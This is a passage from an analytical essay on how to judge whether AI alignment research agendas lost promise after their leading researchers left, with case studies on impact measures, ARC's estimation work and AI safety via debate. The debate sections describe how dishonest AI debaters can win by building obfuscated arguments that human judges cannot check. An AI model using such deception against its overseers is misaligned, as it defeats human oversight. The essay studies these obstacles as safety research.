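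Suppose an agent can take a short route that shoves a box irreversibly into a corner, or a longer one that disturbs nothing. Before any penalty, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long one 0.8. Shoving the box changes the agent's prospects on three auxiliary goals from 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, an average change of about 0.27. The penalty is λ times this average. If λ is 0.5, the short route scores 0.9 − 0.13 = 0.77, so the agent takes the long route. If λ is 0.1, the short route scores 0.87, so the agent shoves the box. Nobody has told the agent that boxes matter, but the hope is that an agent that stays able to do many random things will also stay able to do what people really want.

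AUP's early results were good. Turner told AXRP in September 2021 that in fairly large simulated environments a single random goal was enough, and that the penalised agent sometimes did better at its original task than an agent without the penalty. AUP also had known flaws, including one for which Turner had no clean solution. In an example from one of Krakovna's papers, an agent opens a door on its way out, and the wind will wreck the inside of the house unless the agent closes it. AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, so closing the door counts as an impact and the agent has a reason to leave it open.

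#### Doubts from before the exit

Other researchers were sceptical from early on. When Oliver Habryka recommended a grant to Turner in 2019, he wrote that work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment. He added that several researchers agreed with him, and that others whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work. His criticism went against his own interest, since the grant he was recommending would pay for this research.

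Turner responded by asking the field for objections in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*. Rohin Shah thought it would be hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the AI do anything useful. Another respondent pointed out that any important action changes the weather, who meets whom and which children are born. A measure could ignore the trivial changes only if it reflected what people care about, and designers who could teach an AI what people care about might not need an impact measure. Evan Hubinger concluded in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* that impact measures weren't very promising either for giving an AI the right objective or for making sure it had learned that objective. He still thought a better understanding of impact could be extremely helpful.

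In early 2020, about two years before he stopped, Turner published his credences. He gave a 25% chance that a simple closed-form solution to catastrophe avoidance exists, and 65% that some version of AUP would solve side effects for a very wide range of real tasks, as long as the agents were less capable than people. He was 70% confident that AIs with bad goals tend to cause catastrophes by seeking power, and 85% confident that, if so, the idea behind AUP would prevent them. Multiplying the last two gives about 60% for the idea working in principle, far more than the 25% he gave to a simple closed-form solution.

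Even then, Turner wasn't very excited about using impact measures on advanced AI. He expected competition to push developers to weaken the penalty, and he thought the first to weaken it too far could cause a disaster. He valued the research mainly for clarifying what impact and power are. He also told a critic that he might change direction when he finished his PhD, in about two years. In the 2021 interview he repeated the worry about competition and added that impact measures did nothing to ensure an AI learns the goal its designers intended.

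#### Turner's later explanations

Turner finished his PhD in mid-2022 and stopped working on impact measures. In a retrospective that year he called AUP "pointless" for aligning artificial general intelligence and wished he had stopped much sooner. He thought he had stayed partly because proving theorems on a familiar problem was comfortable.

By then he was excited about a new theory of how AI systems and people acquire their values, which he was developing with Quintin Pope. He noticed that he had become more pessimistic about AUP and several other agendas at the same time, even though the new theory had given him no specific objection to them. He suspected that he had never had much hope for the older approaches and could only admit it once he had something else to hope for. If so, his doubts were real and the new project merely let him voice them. But he would have felt much the same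 if the new project had created the doubts.

The earlier record helps to decide between these. He published his worries about competition in 2020, so he didn't invent them to justify leaving. But he still had some hope for the idea, giving it a 60% chance of working in principle, and his estimate of its value had clearly fallen by 2022. His practical doubts also didn't stop him from working on AUP for another two years. The end of his PhD and a new, more exciting theory better explain the timing.

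In October 2024 Turner gave a different account. He had expected advanced AI to come from robots and from agents trained in simulated games, but it came from language models. A robot built on a language model would presumably know that its owner wants the vase intact. Turner's account is weak evidence about why he left, because much of the progress in language models came after mid-2022, but it is better evidence about whether the agenda lost promise, since anyone can check whether current systems make the kind of mistake AUP was designed to prevent.

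Neither retrospective directly contradicts the 65% credence, which was about weaker agents. "Pointless" referred to artificial general intelligence. In 2024 Turner still thought that AUP might help agents built on language models to check with their users before doing anything drastic, though he said that simply asking the agents to check might work as well. Someone who read only the 2022 verdict could wrongly conclude that he had given up on both aims.

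#### Whether the witnesses are independent

Krakovna agreed, in her reply to the 2022 retrospective, that impact measures weren't very useful for alignment, apart from reducing confusion, and wrote that she too had moved on. Two leading researchers seemed to have reached the same conclusion.

Turner and Krakovna had not reached this conclusion in isolation from each other. Their methods were closely related, and Krakovna had given Turner feedback on the series of posts that ended with his credences. She also wrote her reply after reading his retrospective, so his wording may have influenced hers. Her decision to move on is better evidence than her agreement, because she made that decision before she replied. She was also willing to contradict him. Turner regretted the time he had spent on a mathematical theory of why AIs might seek power, but she defended that work as useful, partly because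 it helped her convince machine-learning researchers that alignment is hard.

The people who expressed doubts in 2019 did so three years before Turner left, so their views are more independent of his departure. But their views weren't fully independent of one another, because they answered in the same public discussion and one began by calling his concern similar to another's.

An example with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether researchers judge independently. Suppose a researcher would voice doubts with a probability of 60% if their agenda had lost its promise, and 20% if it hadn't. One such statement is then three times as probable if the agenda lost its promise as if it didn't, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. If two researchers judge separately and both voice doubts, the ratio is 3 × 3 = 9. Now suppose the second researcher adopts the first one's view half of the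 time and judges separately otherwise. The probability that both voice doubts becomes 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48 if promise was lost, and 0.2 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.12 if it wasn't. The second researcher's doubts then raise the ratio only from 3 to 4.

The testimony on impact measures is still fairly strong evidence that a penalty of this kind wouldn't make very powerful AI safe. People in different roles doubted that it would, some of them years before anyone left, and they gave reasons that others could examine. The testimony is much weaker evidence about whether the approach could have helped with less capable agents, which most of the critics weren't discussing. Turner and Krakovna had both moved on by mid-2022, so we also can't tell from their statements whether the work would have continued if either had stayed.

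## Whether anyone else took up the work

What other researchers do after a champion leaves is often better evidence about an agenda than anything the champion says. Uptake, meaning work on the agenda's problems by people other than the champion, is stronger evidence than an opinion because it takes months or years that they could spend on something else. Researchers with the skill, money and freedom to continue an agenda probably find it promising if they do so, and probably don't if they look at it closely and choose something else. Either choice still depends on how promising the agenda seems to them, which may differ from how promising it is.

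Finding no successor is much weaker evidence than finding one. Suppose a capable researcher who examines an agenda takes it up 60% of the time if it is promising and 10% of the time if it isn't. Uptake is then 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as probable for a promising agenda, and a decision not to take it up is 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 times as probable for an unpromising one. But often we know only that nobody continued the work. If there was a 20% chance that a capable researcher examined the agenda, the probability that nobody continues is 1 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 88% for a promising agenda and 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 98% for an unpromising one. That outcome is only about 1.1 times as probable for an unpromising agenda, so we learn almost nothing from it.

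### Why a promising agenda may find no successor

Potential successors may lack knowledge that the champion never wrote down. Duleba (2026) began working full-time with John Wentworth in January 2026 on natural abstractions, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts for describing the world. Despite Duleba's deep background in computer science and software engineering, a few hours of Wentworth's explanations provided about a week of material to study. Without Wentworth, a newcomer would have to reconstruct those explanations from his writing, and one who gave up at that stage would have learned little about whether the agenda was promising.

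Some people understand the problems but can't work on them without permission or funding. A doctoral student needs a supervisor's agreement, an employee needs the company's, and an independent researcher needs a grant. Abram Demski was looking for funding to continue his research after MIRI closed his team. If he had found none and stopped, that would have been evidence about the funders' view of the research rather than his own.

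The champion may also have left behind an aim that nobody knows how to turn into a research problem. In a 2026 overview for ARC, Mike Winer explained which parts of its agenda other people could take on. Academics can easily help estimate how new kinds of neural network behave, because each can choose a kind they know well. Adapting the methods to real-world data currently requires too much background knowledge. Mechanistic anomaly detection, an older idea for noticing when an AI's answer looks good for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold. Winer couldn't begin to explain how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic about it. The researchers mainly lack a well-defined problem, but an outsider might take the inactivity as a sign that ARC had lost faith in the idea.

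A clearer problem can attract someone who previously saw no way to contribute. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a two-week visit in December 2025, after ARC had adopted a more specific goal. The visitor had previously known ARC only for its work on eliciting latent knowledge, which made philosophical sense but was hard to translate into experiments. At ARC, the visitor worked on small projects suited to a background in statistical physics and found the problems "astonishingly concrete". Personal contact also helped, as Winer had invited the visitor after they met at a workshop.

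#### When people read the departure as a verdict

Potential successors may also decline to take up the work because the champion left. They know the champion understands the agenda better than they do, so they treat the departure as evidence that the research is less promising.

Suppose a colleague is 70% confident that an agenda is promising, and believes that champions leave 20% of promising agendas and 80% of unpromising ones, as in the invented example of 100 agendas. After the champion leaves, the colleague's confidence should fall to (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8), or about 37%. This inference is reasonable given what the colleague knows, but if the champion left to care for a parent, the colleague's confidence has almost halved although nothing about the research has changed.

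If the colleague then gives up, the champion's departure has caused the decline by making the agenda seem less promising. To an outsider, this looks the same as an agenda that failed on its merits. The effect can also spread, because the next researcher sees that both the champion and the colleague have left. If ten people turn down the work for this reason, they have made only one independent judgement between them, and it may have been wrong.

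A champion can limit the damage by publicly explaining why they are leaving, but colleagues may not believe a polite explanation. An obvious outside reason is more convincing. If the champion would have accepted a government post whether or not the agenda was going well, the colleague's confidence should stay at 70%.

### Whose decisions are most informative

How much we can learn from a decision depends on what the person knew and what they stood to gain. The table ranks three kinds of potential successor by how much we learn if they take up the work, from most to least.

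| Potential successor | If they take up the work | If they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals, who have argued for a competing approach | Very strong evidence of promise, because they have to admit that the other side had a good idea | Almost no evidence, because they would probably decline anyway |
| Independent groups | Strong evidence, because they have no past work on the agenda to defend | Weak evidence, because they may never have looked closely |
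| Former collaborators | Moderate evidence, because they know the work but may also be protecting a job or years of specialised training | Strong evidence of lost promise, if they had the money and freedom to continue |

The order is almost reversed when people decline to work on the agenda. Former collaborators know the most about it and have the most to lose by abandoning it, so when they stop, that is stronger evidence that it lost promise.

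The ranking is only a starting point. A former collaborator who continues without pay provides better evidence than one who simply keeps a salaried job. A rival who borrows one technique may still think that the rest of the agenda is hopeless. It helps to ask the same questions about each person:

- Did they understand the problems well enough to continue, and would the champion answer their questions?
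- Did they have money, time and permission?
- Did they examine the agenda after the champion left, and is there a draft, grant application or set of notes to show for it?
- What did they do instead?
- Why did they think the champion had left?
- If they continued, did they work on the original problems, and did they get anywhere?

The third question often matters most, because an unrecorded refusal is easy to confuse with never having considered the agenda.

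### How often open-source projects find a successor

There are too few alignment agendas to calculate how often someone new takes one over, but researchers have studied a similar problem in open-source software. Anyone may copy and change an open-source project's code, but a few core developers usually write most of it. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, keeps a dated record of every change, or commit.

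In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) started with the 500 most popular GitHub projects in each of six programming languages and kept the 1,932 that had usable histories. They defined a project's core developers as the smallest group who were the main authors of at least half of its files. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person. A project counted as losing its core when everyone in the group had stopped contributing for at least a year, and as surviving if someone new later did enough work to become a core developer.

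Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on a much larger sample that included many less popular projects.

| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Survived, as a share of those | 128 (41%) | 8,849 (27%) |
| Recoveries that depended on one new core developer | 86% | 96% |
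| Age of survivors when they lost their core | Younger than non-survivors | Older than non-survivors |

In the 2024 paper, it was extremely common for open-source projects to lose their core developers, and 73% of those that did never found a new one. The paper's full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, but these results don't support that very well.

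Part of the difference between 16% and 90% probably comes from how the studies defined a departure. Avelino and colleagues counted a developer as gone if their last commit came at least a year before the project's most recent one. If a sole developer quit and nobody touched the code again, the project's most recent commit was the developer's own, so the project didn't count as abandoned. This leaves out the most complete failures, so 41% probably overstates the survival rate. Nourry and colleagues seem to have counted any year without commits, which would include those failures but also some developers who took a break and came back. In the 2019 study, 18% of core developers had at some point gone more than a year between commits.

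#### Who took over, and why

In just over half of the surviving projects in the 2019 study, all the new core developers had contributed before the loss, and in another 41% they were all newcomers. The new developers arrived within a year in 64% of cases and during the second year in another 23%. If 41% of all projects survive, a project that has found nobody after two years has about an 8% chance of finding someone later. The chance may be a little higher, because some projects had lost their developers too recently for a late successor to appear.

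Avelino and colleagues also e-mailed 144 of the new core developers and got 33 replies. Of those who gave their reasons, 53% said they were using the software themselves, 34% wanted to contribute to an open-source project, and 16% wanted to keep the project alive. The most common barrier was lack of time, mentioned by 26%, and 19% had trouble getting access to the main copy of the code, sometimes because its owners had disappeared. Friendly and active owners or members had helped 41%. The survey included only people who had succeeded in taking over, so it missed those who considered it and declined, who could have explained why most projects found nobody.

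Neither study shows how many of the failed projects were worth saving. Avelino and colleagues suggested that the non-survivors, which were typically older, had either been finished or failed to attract anyone. They checked the introductory files of all 187 and found only one that described its software as complete. That makes it less likely that the projects had been finished, but developers rarely announce that their software has become obsolete. The two studies' findings also conflict on whether older projects are more or less likely to survive, so age isn't a reliable guide.

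The most useful result for alignment is that even very popular open-source projects often went without a successor, although their code was public and many users had a practical reason to keep them running. An alignment agenda usually has no users who urgently need its next result, and much of it may exist only in the champion's head. Agendas could easily survive less often than software projects, even if they are just as worthwhile. A funder can improve the odds by paying someone to continue the work, which few open-source projects can do.

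### The case of the Alignment Research Center

Other people at ARC continued the work. The US government announced Christiano's appointment to its AI Safety Institute on 16 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). Jacob Hilton, who had worked with him as a researcher at ARC, led the organisation in his absence. *Jacob Hilton*, a profile by the research training programme MATS, gives his title as executive director. LessWrong's list of posts about ARC dates Christiano's announcement of his return to that job to 4 August 2026. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research.

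One sign of trouble was that ARC had paused hiring for its theory team by January 2024, three months before Christiano's appointment became public. Someone looking only at staff numbers could blame the pause on his departure. He may have known by then that he would leave, but ARC could equally have paused hiring for unrelated reasons.

#### What ARC did without him in charge

ARC tries to work out how a neural network will behave by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, rather than testing it on examples. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* explains why this could matter for safety. Tests might show that an AI does something catastrophic on at most one input in a million. That bound is too weak if billions of people will use the AI for years, and nobody can run enough tests to establish a probability as low as 10⁻³⁰. But if analysis shows that a catastrophe requires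 three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, then its probability is below 10⁻³⁰.

In 2025 ARC reorganised its research around a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that analysis can always estimate a network's average behaviour at least as accurately as random tests with the same amount of computation. Eric Neyman wrote in an ARC update, dated 18 November 2025 on LessWrong, that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress at the fastest pace he had seen since he first interned there in 2022. He attributed most of this to the new goal.

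There is also technical evidence of progress. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies simple networks with random weights. It presents a method for estimating a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The method summarises the known distribution of inputs with statistics called cumulants. The first two kinds are the averages and the covariances, and the rest describe how far the distribution is from a bell curve. The method then calculates how each layer changes these statistics, and the averages at the last layer are the estimate.

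For a network n units wide, random testing takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a typical error of ε. Wu and colleagues proved that their method takes time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and a particular class of networks. In experiments on networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the method beat random testing by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Using about as much computation as 5,700 random tests, it also estimated the probabilities of events about a hundred times too rare for that many tests to measure, with an error under 30%.

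The most elaborate version did worse than random testing on networks with eight hidden layers. The method also has good guarantees only for random networks, whereas the AI systems people worry about have been trained. The result therefore shows that ARC's researchers could solve a hard problem on the way to their goal, but it is far from showing that the goal is achievable.

#### How far Christiano was really away

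Christiano's name kept appearing on ARC's research. Six months after his appointment, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) listed him as one of five authors, with no ARC affiliation. The paper is about the principle that a good estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. The authors are in alphabetical order, so his being listed first doesn't show how much he contributed, and he may have done his part before he left.

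Wu and colleagues list six authors for the November 2025 update, and he isn't one of them. But he is joint senior author, with Hilton, of their May 2026 paper, and ARC calls him a collaborator in its post about the paper. Senior authors usually direct or advise a project, so he was probably involved before his return in August. The paper gives him an ARC e-mail address, but this is a revised version, so someone may have added the address after he came back. Nothing public shows how much time he spent on the project.

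Christiano's government work may also have become lighter before he returned. He describes himself as a former technical lead at the institute and its successor, and a current technical adviser, but doesn't say when his role changed.

The central method of the 2026 paper extends one he published with Neyman and Mark Xu in 2022. His colleagues were building on his ideas, probably with his help. He had stopped running ARC, but he may never have stopped working on the agenda.

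#### How much the case can tell us

ARC's agenda evidently didn't need Christiano as its full-time leader to survive for two years, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. Hilton already knew the work, the organisation had salaried researchers, and Christiano was still available to some extent. His colleagues also had little reason to think he had left because he'd lost confidence in the agenda, since a senior government post was an obvious reason to leave. An agenda with one researcher and no organisation would have none of these advantages.

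The people who continued the work were mostly former collaborators, so their uptake is only moderate evidence of promise. Some evidence also comes from outside ARC. The UK AI Security Institute helped fund the 2026 paper, although Geoffrey Irving, Christiano's former OpenAI colleague, has worked at the institute and commented on drafts. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Dunbar and Aaronson on a conjecture ARC had posed. Other researchers had used related methods on neural networks for their own purposes, which suggests that the mathematics is useful but not that it will help with alignment.

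ARC changed its goal in 2025, which makes it hard to tell how Christiano's departure and return affected its work. His absence might have contributed to the fast progress reported that year, since research has found that outsiders publish more in a field after one of its leading scientists dies. But the change of goal might have worked just as well, or better, with Christiano in charge. The report also came from an employee, in a post that invited readers to apply for jobs at ARC.

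Christiano had plenty of other options, so his decision to return is evidence that he still found the agenda promising after seeing these results. It is weaker evidence than a rival's decision would be, because he founded ARC and had helped develop its methods.

Comparing ARC's work before and after Christiano's return won't answer the question either. He still advises the government and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so he isn't giving ARC all of his time. ARC also plans to hire more people and automate more of its research with AI, which could speed up its work no matter who leads it. The team has changed too. ARC now lists five full-time researchers, including Christiano, but not Neyman or George Robinson, his co-author on the 2026 paper.

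## What the open problems left behind show

When nobody continues an agenda, we rarely know whether anyone capable considered taking it up, but the problems it left unsolved are easier to examine. If useful work remained, the champion's departure is a plausible explanation for the decline. If the remaining problems were hopeless or no longer mattered, the agenda would probably have declined even if the champion had stayed.

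| State of the problem | Explanation it favours | What could mislead us |
|---|---|---|
| Solved | Neither, since the work may have stopped because it was finished | Researchers may have solved only an easy version |
| Refuted | Lost promise | The refutation may cover one method and leave the wider idea intact |
| Blocked by a known obstacle | Lost promise, if capable people tried to get past it and failed | Someone may find a way round it later |
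| Made irrelevant by new technology | Lost promise | The technology may have arrived after the decline |
| Too vague to work on | Either | The champion may have understood the problem better than the write-up suggests |
| Clear and untried | Departure, or a lack of money | People may have left it alone because the answer wouldn't matter |

We need to know the state of each problem when the agenda declined, which may differ from its state now. For example, language models have made some of Turner's work on side effects look unnecessary, but much of the progress in language models came after he stopped. Conversely, a problem that looks easy with today's AI tools may have been out of reach for one person in 2019.

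Vague problems are the hardest to interpret. Some are hard for anyone to state precisely, as Jessica Taylor came to believe about her agenda at MIRI. Others are clear to the champion, who never wrote them down properly. We can sometimes find out which kind a problem is by talking to the champion, if they are willing to spend an afternoon on it.

The problems an agenda leaves behind also differ in importance. If everything depends on one blocked problem, having ten clear, untried problems that come after it does little to make the agenda promising.

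### Could someone name the next step?

A long list of open problems is weak evidence that an agenda has a future, though champions and their successors often cite one. A hopeless agenda can have a long list too: someone designing a perpetual-motion machine could list many unsolved problems about bearings and magnets. The length of a list also depends on how much time someone spent writing it.

A useful test of an agenda's open problems is whether a competent person could name the next step and expect to learn something from it. Some problems fail this test because they are too vague for anyone to say what to do next. Others fail because the result wouldn't change anyone's mind. For example, Turner's penalty had already worked in simulated environments, and one more success there would not have answered the worry that competing developers would weaken it.

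When only the champion can name the next step, even a promising agenda is in danger once they leave. If several people can name one and still nobody takes it, they probably lack the money or time, or have better things to do.

Hindsight makes the test too easy to pass, because once someone has found a way forward, it seems obvious that others could have found it. Next steps that people wrote down at the time are therefore much better evidence than ones reconstructed later, and we have several for one well-known agenda.

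### The case of AI safety via debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both systems see a question and give an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

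One of their examples shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below a billion. The judge can't count them but can check whether a single number is prime. One debater, Alice, states how many there are in total and how many are in the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to that half. Alice then splits it in two, and they repeat the process. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks it.

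Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised version of the game, in which the debaters have unlimited computing power. The judge is an algorithm limited to polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. By checking an answer from a single AI, the judge could settle questions in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. With two perfect debaters, it can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE is believed to be much larger than NP.

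The experimental evidence was slight. A program identified handwritten digits from six pixels correctly 59.4% of the time on its own, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters chose the pixels, one of them arguing for the wrong digit. Irving and colleagues left formal tests with human debaters to future work. So in 2018 debate's central problem was clear but untried, and the obvious next step was to have people play the game and see whether the honest side won.

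#### The obstacle

Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI and that she ran these experiments, in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how dishonest debaters kept finding ways to win and how the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, when dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose the most convenient meaning, the team let their opponents question a copy of the debater that hadn't seen the later argument. When debaters kept steering back to the same question, the team deducted points for choosing the topic.

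Then the team found a problem it couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is easy to prove composite but extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X, so it has no prime factors. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but can't reliably tell which without being able to factor the number. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might see through this particular trick. But in the physics debates, they couldn't find a way to tell such arguments from honest ones, which were also long and could also fail because of a few bad steps.

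Checking a sample of the steps doesn't help much. Suppose a dishonest argument has 100 steps and one is wrong. If the judge checks 20 at random, there is an 80% chance that all 20 are correct. An honest argument would always pass this check, so passing is only 1.25 times as likely for an honest argument as for the dishonest one.

Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory several years earlier. The new finding was that it came up often when people debated in ordinary language. The 2018 theorem did not rule it out, because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the error. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debaters with limited computing power can establish little more than they could by writing out the whole argument for someone to check. They suspected that iterated amplification had the same limitation.

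A known obstacle now blocked debate, but Barnes and Christiano still had two ideas to try. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find errors, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without an argument for it. Barnes and Christiano expected theory or machine-learning experiments to be more useful for the second than further debates between people.

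Barnes was still a researcher at OpenAI when she discussed debate on AXRP in April 2021. By September 2022 she was recruiting for a project at ARC on evaluating AI models, according to LessWrong's list of posts about ARC. Someone who looked only at her experiments would see work that reached an obstacle and then lost its lead researcher.

#### Irving's moves

Irving had left OpenAI before the team reported the obstacle. He joined in 2017 and spent two years as a member of the technical staff, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* (2024), so he left in about 2019.

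| Period | Irving's employer | Theoretical work on debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to about 2019 | OpenAI | The original proposal (2018) |
| To early 2024 | DeepMind, later Google DeepMind | Doubly-efficient debate (2023) |
| 2024 to May 2026 | UK AI Safety Institute, later the AI Security Institute | Prover-estimator debate (2025) |
| From 2026 | Resolution, a nonprofit first called Sequent | A revised version of the 2025 paper (July 2026) |

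Irving kept working on debate after he moved into government, though the move could easily be mistaken for a loss of confidence in it. He told TIME that "in the absence of sufficient progress, I need to work on coordination instead", but he was complaining about alignment research in general. In *Why I joined AISI*, he also gave a reason unrelated to debate, that too few people were working on coordination.

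He did have less time for technical work. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalled that about 80% of his technical advising was at first on one narrow subject, safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. By the end, only 20% was on a narrow subject, which was then alignment, and he spent the rest advising teams across the institute. The family reasons he gave for leaving were that his partner was better off in the United States.

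#### Two attempts on the obstacle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, dropped the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of the game, the side arguing for the correct answer can expect to do better even with limited computing time. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could check, which debate was largely meant to avoid.

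In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues tried to keep the short debates. The prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, estimates how likely the various combinations of true and false are, but doesn't have to find the false claim. Alice then picks a smaller claim and bets that Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the claim she picked, and in the last round human judgement settles the bet. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, and loses if she bet in the wrong direction.

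Suppose Alice claims that a number has no factors in any of ten ranges. Bob knows that it has a factor in exactly one of them, but not which one. He can say that each range is equally likely to contain it, so each of Alice's ten claims has a 90% chance of being true, but they can't all be true. Alice can't find the factor either, so her best option is to pick a claim that is probably true and bet that 90% is too low. Bob is then off by only 10 percentage points, and by about one point if she hides the error the same way in the next round. Alice can no longer win just because Bob fails to find her mistake.

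The main theorem compares what Alice can earn by telling the truth with what she can earn otherwise. Let d be the depth of the argument, meaning how many times Alice breaks a claim down, and let ρ measure how sensitive the argument is to errors in its parts. If a suitable argument exists, an honest Alice can expect to earn at least this much on almost all questions, whatever Bob does:

1 / ρ^(d+1)

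Against any Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who holds her average earnings to at most:

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

η is an error margin that Bob can shrink by doing more computation. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, Alice earns at least 1/256 if she is honest. If she is right only half the time, she earns at most 1/512 plus η. Training therefore favours the truth as long as η is well below 1/512.

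That can take a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation grows in proportion to 1/η², which is about 260,000 when η is 1/512. It also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so Alice can break a claim into only a few parts at a time.

The most important assumption is stability. An argument is stable if small chances of error in its parts create only a small chance of error in the conclusion. More exactly, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors gave the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be right is more fragile. If one randomly chosen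 step is wrong, each step has only a 10% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 10. With d = 3, honesty then guarantees Alice only 1/10,000.

If Alice uses an unstable argument, Bob can beat her when she is wrong, but he may also beat her when she is right. The protocol is therefore safe but sometimes useless, for example on long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested having computers check the mathematical parts and leaving the fuzzier claims to debate.

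The theorem also requires the AI to be able to answer every smaller claim in the honest argument, and its guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof shows only that a good enough Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him needs the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that training finds him.

After this work, the obstacle no longer blocked progress, but it was not solved. A year after the paper first appeared, Irving told 80,000 Hours, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." But several of the remaining questions are clear enough to work on. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors asked whether stability is necessary and which kinds of problem allow stable arguments. They also listed the features of the protocol that experimenters should try with language models. Those experiments may be hard to learn from for now because,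 according to Irving, current models can manage only a few turns of adversarial argument before their accuracy collapses.

#### A workable problem or a persistent champion?

Barnes and Christiano had described part of the answer in 2020, which is the best sign that the problem was workable. They suggested looking for a restricted class of arguments, and noted that we can still trust an argument that would take many errors to overturn. Stability is close to a precise version of this idea. People other than Irving could therefore see the direction five years before the theorem, although none of them seems to have turned it into a protocol.

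Other groups also worked on debate without him. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled the game mathematically about a year and a half after the proposal. In a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman said that a research programme with a collaborator at Anthropic had grown as a "fork" of ideas that included the 2018 paper. By 2024 several teams had run debates between language models, and there were some signs that the debates helped judges reach the right answer. Julian Michael argued in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that one remaining training problem looked solvable but might need much more human labour and computing power. If nobody solves that problem, lack of money will be a better explanation than the loss of a champion.

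The theoretical work depended much more on Irving. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors wrote that earlier theoretical work on designing debate protocols consisted mainly of the 2018 proposal and doubly-efficient debate. Irving co-wrote both, and he co-wrote the Brown-Cohen paper too, so without him there might have been no serious theoretical attempt to overcome the obstacle.

Even there, the work had begun to spread. Brown-Cohen is the first author of both later papers and stayed at Google DeepMind after Irving left. An early version of the 2025 paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who work at universities in California and Texas, found and fixed the error, and are now co-authors. Repairing someone else's proof takes more effort than citing it, so it is better evidence of outside interest.

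Barnes and Christiano thought the same obstacle applied to iterated amplification, which faded as a separate agenda while debate survived, so the obstacle alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Debate had a champion who kept returning to it, whereas Christiano had begun to doubt amplification by early 2018 and later moved on. But debate is also easier to try out with language models, and two agendas are too few to separate these explanations.

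If Irving had given up on debate in 2019, the experiments would probably have continued, but the theory would probably have come more slowly or not at all. We can't check this, because he stayed with the agenda through three changes of employer. His commitment may be tested at Resolution, which plans to pursue many lines of research at once. Clark reported in *Import AI 461* that Resolution hoped to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within a couple of years and to raise $100–150 million at first. Irving told 80,000 Hours that his best guess for what will work combines several approaches, only one of which includes debate, so he could gradually stop working on it without a job change to show when.

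### When an insider lists the obstacles

A researcher who leaves can save others a lot of guesswork by writing down what remains unsolved. David Matolcsi worked on theory at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had become very sceptical of its agenda. His three posts about the obstacles are dated between 30 April and 2 May 2025 on LessWrong. ARC supported him in writing them, although they were mostly critical.

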